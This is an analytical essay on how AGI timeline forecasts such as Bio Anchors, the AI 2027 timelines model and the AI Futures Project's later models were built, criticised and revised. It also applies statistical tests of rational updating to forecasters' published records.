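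Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Platt's law does little to undermine the report, which he regarded as a tool for informing timelines. His essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes a similar defence. But if an error of twenty years doesn't refute a model because it only sets rough bounds, the model also gains little support if it turns out to be right.

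In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, and less from events in the world. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't cover such revisions.

### Checking the inputs

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the projections, and John Crox made the comparison using measurements by the research group Epoch AI. He was checking Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Bio Anchors by letting AI systems speed up AI research, but most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

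They were nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, which is impressive given how large the spending became. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress. They assumed that efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, but it tripled every year.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She adjusted this rate downwards because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, because later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Researchers have already made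 the simplest improvements on easy tasks.

The stripped-down calculation shows how much each error mattered. It keeps the requirement at $10^{35}$ operations and changes only the growth rates.

| Inputs | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 2.8× | 1.7× | 4.7× | 2038 |
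| Only computing power corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for nine of the ten years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger or smaller would move the original date by only about five years. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, although the important one here was algorithmic progress rather than Moore's law, his main example.

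When Crox put his corrections into Davidson's 2023 model, its predicted date moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. The corrected growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on that basis cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000. Unlike the growth rates, which are measurements, the 2.5% is a guess, as he acknowledged. AI's achievements enter the model through this guess, since more capable systems would have led him to a higher percentage and an earlier date.

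Crox warned that even the corrected figure for algorithmic progress might be too low. He thought OpenAI's gains between o1 and o3, two models that reason at length before answering, suggested that this progress might be speeding up, perhaps to tenfold a year or more. He was also unsure how far the new techniques would take language models. If algorithms had improved tenfold every year since 2020, effective compute would have grown 36-fold a year, and the stripped-down calculation would give a date of about 2028.

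### Refuted or repaired?

The data don't show whether Bio Anchors is a bad model or a good model with one bad number. Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

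Bayes' rule gives some guidance about which part of a model to doubt when a prediction fails. Suppose an observer in 2020 gives a 60% probability to the central idea of Bio Anchors, that transformative AI will arrive at about the time effective compute reaches the level the biological comparisons indicate. She gives a 40% probability to Cotra's growth rates being right, and treats the two as independent, so the probability that both are true is 24%. Suppose AI then improves much faster than it could have if both were true, and that this was equally likely in each of the other cases. She rules out the case where both are true and divides the probabilities of the other cases by the remaining 76%. Her probability for the central idea falls from 60% to 47%, and for the growth rates from 40% to 21%.

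Next, somebody measures the growth rates and finds that they were wrong. This fully explains the surprise, so her probability for the central idea returns to 60%. Duhem's problem is less serious here than in many sciences because people can measure each input to Bio Anchors separately. The measurements refuted the growth rates and the median of 2052 that depended on them, but neither refuted nor confirmed the central idea.

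One of the anchors, based on the assumption that planning a few seconds ahead would be enough for transformative AI, has also failed. Current systems can do most tasks that take people seconds, but transformative AI has not arrived. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the anchor with the longest planning horizon, measured in years, erred the other way by requiring too much. The two errors cancel, so removing both anchors would hardly change the average. Alexander says he can't tell whether this was good design or luck.

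The model's stated uncertainty also did badly, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had traced this to Cotra entering important quantities, such as algorithmic progress, as single values instead of ranges. If she had given even a one-in-three chance to algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, early dates would have been much more probable from the start.

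Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who tried to improve on Popper, offered a way to judge repairs to a theory. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its members protect and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Such adjustments are normal, and a programme is progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as when astronomers defended Newton's laws by predicting Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures after the event.

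Forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power looked like a degenerating programme for a long time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach from Moravec, who moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040, through Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, to Cotra. Moravec counted the operations a brain performs, whereas Cotra counted the operations needed to train one. Yudkowsky complained that forecasters were replacing one biological quantity with another, which is what Lakatos warned about, though Yudkowsky didn't use Lakatos's terms.

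The record has been better since 2020. Cotra predicted that spending on computing power would rise enormously and that AI would keep improving as it did. Both happened, though many people in 2020 expected neither. Yudkowsky had expected researchers to reach AGI by a method that used computing power differently. Alexander sees no such break so far. Developers did begin to let models use much more computation while answering around 2024, but he considers this change too small to count. It fits Yudkowsky's description fairly well, though, and Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error.

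Crox's repair also predicts full automation around 2030. This prediction is new and could be proved wrong within a few years. Lakatos would have waited to see whether it came true before calling the repair progressive.

### How much could the parameters be adjusted?

In 2026, Alexander defended Cotra's model by arguing that she built nearly all of it correctly. He says that with one number changed, it would have produced in 2020 the forecast that well-informed people reached six years later. He finds this encouraging for forecasting in general, but concedes that one bad estimate can ruin a project.

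A weakness of this defence is that it compares the corrected model with current opinion, not with when AGI actually arrives. Many of today's forecasters have looked at the same growth in effective compute, so we would expect some agreement even if they are all wrong.

The more serious reply is that the model had enough free parameters to give almost any date. In the simplified version, requirements between $10^{31}$ and $10^{39}$ operations, combined with growth rates between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, yield every year from 2028 to 2049. A modeller who felt that 2050 was respectable and 2030 was not could have chosen parameters that gave a date near 2050 without noticing her bias. If she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have looked harder for reasons to raise the requirement. Cotra's 2022 revision gives this some support, because she changed several judgements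 and brought her date forward by a decade while opinion around her was moving the same way.

Other evidence points against it. Cotra had hardly any published measurements of algorithmic progress to choose from, and she said which way she had adjusted them and why. Her employer's models also did not converge on the same number. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalls that only Bio Anchors had a median about thirty years away, while Davidson's semi-informative priors gave much later dates and his 2023 model gave earlier ones. Platt's law fits the computing-power forecasts only loosely. Moravec's two dates were 22 and 41 years ahead, Davidson's 2023 model gave about 20 years, and Crox's version gives five.

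Cotra published her parameters in 2020, which limited how she or anyone else could adjust them later and let Crox identify which inputs had failed and by how much. People now measure the growth rates, so a defender of Bio Anchors has little room to adjust them, but can still adjust the estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. If effective compute passes $10^{35}$ operations in the early 2030s without transformative AI, the defender can move to a higher anchor, as the report's own distribution allows. If developers could sustain growth of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would pass the evolutionary anchor of $10^{45}$ operations in about 2041, and the model has no higher anchor.

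## Can a model give nearly the same date whatever data it is fed?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own coding in March 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used an accompanying timelines model to argue that 2027 was a plausible year. Critics who ran the code found that part of the model still gave nearly the same date when they made present-day AI a million times weaker.

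The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast this in two ways, and most of the dispute concerned the simpler one, which extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. Jurkovic assumed a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks of work, and Lifland assumed ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. They set the horizon's current doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and 3.5 months for the latest models.

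They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and 45% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. One argument for superexponential growth was that the trend had recently sped up. Another was that, at least for people, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day projects.

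Finally, the simulation adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and shortens the total time to account for AI helping with the research.

### A curve that reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes $T$ months, the next takes $0.9T$, the one after that $0.81T$, and so on. The time needed for $n$ doublings is therefore

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10T\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

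As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into $10T$. If $T$ is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

Suppose the target is one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 15 minutes takes 9.4 doublings, which last $45 \times (1 - 0.9^{9.4}) \approx 28$ months. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, without counting any help from AI with the research.

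| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.4 | 19 months | 24 months |
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 36 months | 69 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 25.3 | 42 months | 114 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 45 months | 203 months |

An AI that starts at 15 milliseconds is 60,000 times worse than one that starts at 15 minutes, but on the superexponential curve it reaches the target only 14 months later. With a constant doubling time the delay is about 71 months.

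This happens because the simulation always sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, whatever the starting horizon. The weaker AI completes its slow doublings while its horizon is still a fraction of a second. By the time it reaches 15 minutes, it is doubling every 0.8 months, whereas the simulation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors need 4.5 months to double from the same point.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

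Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the code, showed this behaviour with perturbation tests, in which he changed one input by a large amount and checked whether the output responded. He reran the simulation with very different starting horizons, and the most likely arrival date stayed at around 2027. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, describes an extreme version of this test by a Reddit user, who set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

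Lifland's first defence was that Johnson's medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, which he considered a large difference. He thought it reasonable that the peak did not move, because the model assumes that investment and the supply of researchers will grow more slowly from about 2029, which makes progress most likely before then.

He was right that the median moved, but the superexponential simulations contributed little to the change. With his weights, they make up 45% of the total, and nearly all of them finish within a few years whatever the starting horizon. The median is therefore the date by which another 5% of the total have finished, which is the fastest 9% of the other simulations. Those other simulations are mostly exponential, so their dates depend on the starting horizon. When Johnson ran the superexponential simulations alone, with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours,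 the dates hardly changed.

After seeing this, Lifland conceded that the behaviour was probably wrong. He said he would have thought rapid superexponential growth much less likely if AI had a far shorter horizon, so he had in effect chosen those settings to suit the current horizon. The authors later said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that an AI with a 15-minute horizon always needs 4.5 months for its next doubling. An AI starting at 15 milliseconds would then take 24 months for its first doubling and about 195 months to reach 15 minutes. With this correction, a worse start affects the superexponential curve more than the exponential one.

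The correction doesn't answer Johnson's other objection. The model already assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and this alone could explain why METR's trend had become steeper. Treating the same steepening as evidence that longer tasks are inherently easier to master would count it twice. Lifland replied that these are separate processes and that a forecast should include both. They are separate, but a single change in the trend can't fully support each of them.

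In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, crediting Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The simulation now gives growth a 25% chance of being superexponential at the current horizon and a rising chance at longer ones, instead of fixing this at the start. The revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, but Lifland and Jurkovic attribute only five months of that to the new treatment of superexponential growth and the other thirteen to allowing for diminishing returns to research.

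### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past, where its output could be compared with what had happened. The simulation multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a factor that starts at 1.1 today and reaches 8.5, in Lifland's median case, when the superhuman coder arrives. Extended back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI was making research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made it 3% to 30% faster.

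The cause was a bug in the code, which interpolated the whole speed multiplier when Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5. As a result, halfway to the superhuman coder, AI in the model was tripling the speed of algorithmic research when it should have been less than doubling it. For a path that would take five years at the 2024 pace, the mistaken formula gives about 31 months and the intended one about 39. The authors found that fixing the bug delayed their median by nine months.

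They also found that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past data much better after the fix, though they admitted that this was partly luck because they hadn't checked it before publication. GPT-3's horizon was about two seconds in METR's data. By a rough calculation, going from there to 15 minutes should have taken 69 months on the superexponential curve and 40 months with a constant 4.5-month doubling time. It actually took about 57 months, so the result is mixed. They give such early points little weight because METR measured them on a different set of very short tasks.

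The shape of the curve cannot be determined from past data. titotal fitted two superexponential formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 the AI 2027 formula gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to 2035, or never.

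In the more complicated method, which Lifland preferred, one set of data had no direct effect on the output. The write-up fits a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI will match the best humans on them. But the simulation uses dates that the forecasters entered by hand, not the estimate from the curve, so changing the scores would change the output only if a forecaster entered a new date in response. The authors replied that the fit had informed their judgement, but they agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and later dropped it.

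The authors drew the curve they shared with the public as an illustration, separately from the model. Two of them then pointed to new METR results that lay close to this curve, but those results could not confirm or refute the model until someone compared them with the model's predictions. The authors apologised and said that the comparison would have favoured them more if they had used a real simulation, because the illustrative curve showed faster progress in 2025 than the model predicted.

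The authors disputed most of the critique but paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. Together, the corrections moved the median of the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. titotal objects most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". The authors answered that people must make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

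### Which fault makes a model hard to refute?

The original model had two faults, which have different consequences. It was insensitive to one measurement, the current time horizon, and its results depended on an assumption nobody had tested, the 10% shortening.

Because the model's dates barely change with the starting horizon, we learn little about them from measuring it, but the model can still be proved wrong. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon by early 2029, and the model would be wrong if that didn't happen. The dates also depend on the doubling time. The wait for any given horizon on the superexponential curve is proportional to $T$, so if METR's next results implied a first doubling of nine months, the wait for a one-month horizon would grow from 28 months to 56.

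The untested assumption is a bigger problem, because evidence about it arrives late. The next table shows the horizon each curve predicts, starting from 15 minutes and again leaving out help from AI.

| Months after the start | Constant 7-month doubling | Constant 4.5-month doubling | 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49 minutes | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
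| 36 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 5 working years |

After a year, the two curves that start with a 4.5-month doubling differ by only about 20%, which measurement error could easily hide. After two years they differ almost fourfold, but by then the superexponential curve is only four months from a one-month horizon. A forecaster choosing between the curves in 2025 could get almost no help from the following year's data, although the choice changes the date by more than a year.

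The authors therefore rely mainly on a theoretical argument. They expect AI eventually to beat humans at coding tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon, measured against humans, infinite. Exponential growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. titotal replies that an infinite horizon would describe a task that takes a person forever, and that AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. The authors answer that an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. After this exchange, they said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

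Even if their argument is right, it shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point. The forecast depends on when it bends, which the argument doesn't establish. Lifland has the impression from his own coding that the bend becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months.

The May revision reflects this view by letting the bend begin later. The model now gives more sensible results when someone lowers the starting horizon, but it is also harder to refute. Two years of steady exponential growth would have counted heavily against a curve that bends immediately, but they count much less against one that may start to bend only at horizons AI has not yet reached.

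A forecaster can limit this problem by treating the weights on the shapes as probabilities and updating them as data comes in. Suppose METR measures a horizon of ten hours after two years, and that this is five times as likely with a constant doubling time as with immediate superexponential growth. Lifland's original weights of 45% each should then become 75% and 15%, if we keep the weight on slowing growth at 10%. The simulation doesn't update the weights itself, because the forecaster types them in.

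### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier methods in December 2025. The main milestone of the new model is the automated coder, an AI that can take over all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. The model projects effective compute, as Bio Anchors did.
2. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. This replaces the comparison with the human brain.
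3. As effective compute approaches that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, so researchers can run more experiments. Computing power for experiments limits how many.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), gives the research effort, $R$.
5. Research effort improves the software, which raises effective compute, and the loop repeats.

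Software efficiency, $S$, grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If research effort stays constant, growth slows as $S$ rises. The April model had no such term, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have made software efficiency grow twice as fast for ever.

Once coding is automated, the model tracks AI's research taste as it rises to the level of the best human researcher and then to superintelligence. If taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates even without more computing power or better coding. This happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings.

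With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the April model to December 2031. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need, each added about a year. Revised parameters accounted for the rest, including about 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. New measurements of the underlying trend therefore produced about an eighth of the change. The AI Futures Project attributes the shift mainly to better modelling of how AI automates AI research.

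The forecast still depends heavily on the assumed shape of growth. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth and kept his other settings, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date became 2030. On the model's website, Lifland made each doubling only 1% easier than the last and got January 2040.

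The horizon an automated coder needs is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo wonders whether a month would be enough or it would take a hundred years, a difference of about ten doublings. One reader of the model points out that it's unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, since long projects involve feedback from managers and many interacting parts. If METR stopped measuring horizons, nobody could tell whether the curve was bending, and Kokotajlo worried that it might have to stop by 2027 because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people.

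### Other anchors for the same milestone

For these reasons, in the summer of 2026 the group added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on an index of AI capability. The forecaster extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

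The authors prefer the other new anchor, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus one and assume in the simplest version that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

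The required level matters much less here than for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The full model lets uplift grow somewhat faster than exponentially as AI approaches the milestone, but the forecast depends much less on this.

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he estimated the inputs to all three himself. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs for it.

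The uplift calculation, unlike the superexponential part of the April model, responds strongly to its starting value. Current uplift is also hard to measure. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but warned that this was probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the automated coder is 13 months away if uplift is 4 and 44 months away if it is 1.04.

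## Do published AGI forecasts move as the rule requires?

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, but a forecaster who publishes updates leaves a record of revisions to examine in the meantime. Conservation of expected evidence implies two statistical tests for such a record.

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether past revisions predict later ones. He considered people who repeatedly forecast one fixed quantity, such as next year's economic growth. Write $r_t$ for the revision a forecaster makes at time $t$, and look for a relationship of the form

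$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the part that her previous revision doesn't predict. If each forecast is her best estimate of the average, $a$ and $b$ are both zero. A positive $b$ means that one rise tends to bring another, so she could have made part of the second rise when she made the first. Nordhaus found this pattern in forecasts of economic growth and energy use, and concluded that forecasters let surprises into their numbers too slowly.

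Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how far a probability travels with how much uncertainty it removes on the way. For a probability that starts at $p_0$ and ends at $p_T$, they define

$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \qquad \text{uncertainty reduction} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. To see why, take a single revision from $p$ to $q$ and subtract one from the other:

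$$(q-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big] = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

She knows $p$ before the news arrives, and $q-p$ averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the right-hand side also averages zero. The same is true of every later revision.

A forecaster might give 20% to AGI by 2030 and expect next year's news to raise that to 40% with probability one-third and otherwise lower it to 10%. Movement is the squared change in her probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is that probability. Going to 40% produces movement of 0.04 and raises her uncertainty by 0.08. Going to 10% produces movement of 0.01 and lowers her uncertainty by 0.07. The expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are therefore both 0.02. But a forecaster who starts at 40% and makes ten moves between 40% and 60% accumulates movement of 0.40, although she had only 0.24 of uncertainty to remove.

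Augenblick and Rabin found that individual forecasters in a geopolitical tournament changed their probabilities too much for the amount by which their uncertainty fell. Movement and uncertainty reduction were much closer to equal for a statistical model of baseball games and for prices on a betting exchange. People who overreact to news or neglect what they knew before it typically move too much, while people who underreact or favour evidence for what they already believe typically move too little.

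Both tests are hard to apply to AGI forecasts. Nordhaus's test assumes that the forecaster reports a mean, but most AGI forecasters report a median date, which doesn't have to obey the rule. Augenblick and Rabin's test needs a series of probabilities for the same proposition, which few AGI forecasters publish.

### Two forecasters' medians

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually long records of their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI. The April 2026 entries are their January dates adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

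| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
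| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Several of these entries are inexact or not directly comparable. Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough inferences from the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. His 2030 date referred to a "point of no return", and in 2023 he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI. Both now forecast AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Rodriguez and Cox report that in mid-2026 Kokotajlo's median for a different milestone, full automation of AI research, was the end of 2028.

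In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again changed the question it forecasts. Its members now estimate when AGI would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this. For anyone who had allowed for governments slowing AI down, the change would make the forecast date earlier without any new evidence.

Comparing different kinds of estimates can also make a forecast seem to have been revised when it wasn't. Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median in April 2025 was already 2028. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that he had moved his forecast back from 2027. Some of them also mistook the new model's date under Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's own view.

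With those warnings, we can try a crude version of Nordhaus's test. Each man made eight revisions of about a year or more up to April 2026, which gives seven pairs of neighbouring revisions. In each record, both revisions went in the same direction in five of the seven pairs. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, regardless of the previous one, five or more matching pairs would turn up 23% of the time. Neither record therefore gives much sign of sluggishness, though eight revisions are too few to show much. If the correlation between neighbouring revisions were 0.3, it would take about 45 revisions for it to reach twice its standard error.

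Kokotajlo also made most of his revisions earlier than Lifland. His median has moved by about 48 years in total, counting moves in both directions, and 40 of those came before the end of 2020. Since then it has stayed between 2027 and 2030. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will have made most of the correction in two large steps, years before most forecasters. Lifland made his median 29 years earlier in five steps between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he was discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts people who already expect AGI soon. His reasoning was close to the argument for modesty that Demski rejected, and over the next four years he moved towards the views he had discounted.

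Lifland has also given probabilities for a fixed date, which suits Augenblick and Rabin's test better. He put transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10% in 2021 and at about 20% in July 2022. His January 2026 median implies slightly more than 50%, if we ignore the difference between transformative AI and AGI. Using 10%, 20% and 50%, the movement is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. His uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25, a reduction of −0.16, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.26.

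That gap is unremarkable on one question, though it would be worrying as an average over many. Anyone who moves from a low probability to 50% will have a gap like this, and a perfect Bayesian who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%. Lifland may have started too low in 2021 or overreacted afterwards, or he may have reasoned well both times and received surprising news.

### A shared swing

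Other forecasters revised their dates at about the same times. In 2023 and 2024, most prominent people who have published at least two dated AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier. During 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved theirs later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised their date moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because it treats loosely similar definitions of AGI as the same and rounds the forecasts to four dates.

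The Metaculus median for AGI shifted to a much earlier date after 2022 and to a later one in 2025. It was about 2033 in early 2026, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported February 2033 on 4 September. If that is right, the crowd's date barely changed over months when the individual forecasters were moving theirs earlier. But a crowd's median can move or stay still because different people are forecasting, so it is weaker evidence of how people update than one person's record.

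The swing in experts' AGI timelines looks like excess movement. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes preparing a video about why experts' timelines had been getting longer, only for opinion to reverse as he finished it. He cites an Epoch AI index, combining about 40 benchmarks, by which AI progress became two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace into 2026. Forecasters therefore moved later and then earlier again while the index climbed steadily. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but Wiblin finds no slowdown in late 2025 in any of them.

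A forecaster can reply that usefulness matters more than benchmark scores and needn't rise as smoothly. For most of 2025, people found AI agents too unreliable for real projects. At the end of the year, programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5 and found they could leave it to work alone for hours. Wiblin attributes this to the chance of a mistake at each step falling low enough for long chains of steps to succeed. If so, steady improvement would have looked disappointing until reliability passed a threshold, and someone unsure where the threshold lay could reasonably have moved their forecast later and then earlier.

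Agreement among forecasters doesn't settle the matter, because their revisions are correlated. If every pair of $n$ forecasters has revisions with correlation $\rho$, averaging them is about as informative as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. They see the same benchmark results and product launches, and they also copy each other. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for coding uplift than the data suggested to him, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

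Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast provides a more direct test. He wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and would return to it in one to three months. He added, "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines." The rule would allow this expectation if he meant that his forecast would probably move to a slightly earlier date but might move to a much later one. If he meant that his probability of AGI by some fixed date would rise on average, he should have raised it in December. In April his median did move to an earlier date, but that fits both readings.

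### Errors on short-range questions

A shared direction would be more worrying if forecasters had also been wrong in that direction on questions with known answers. The clearest case comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) made predictions about several technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these concerned AI's abilities: its scores on three benchmarks, and the date it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

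How surprising the four results were together depends on how closely they were linked. If they were independent, superforecasters gave the combination a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and experts about 1 in 500, so the results favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But rapid progress in language models drove all four. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chances rise to 2.3% and 8.6%, and the factor falls to about 4.

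The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

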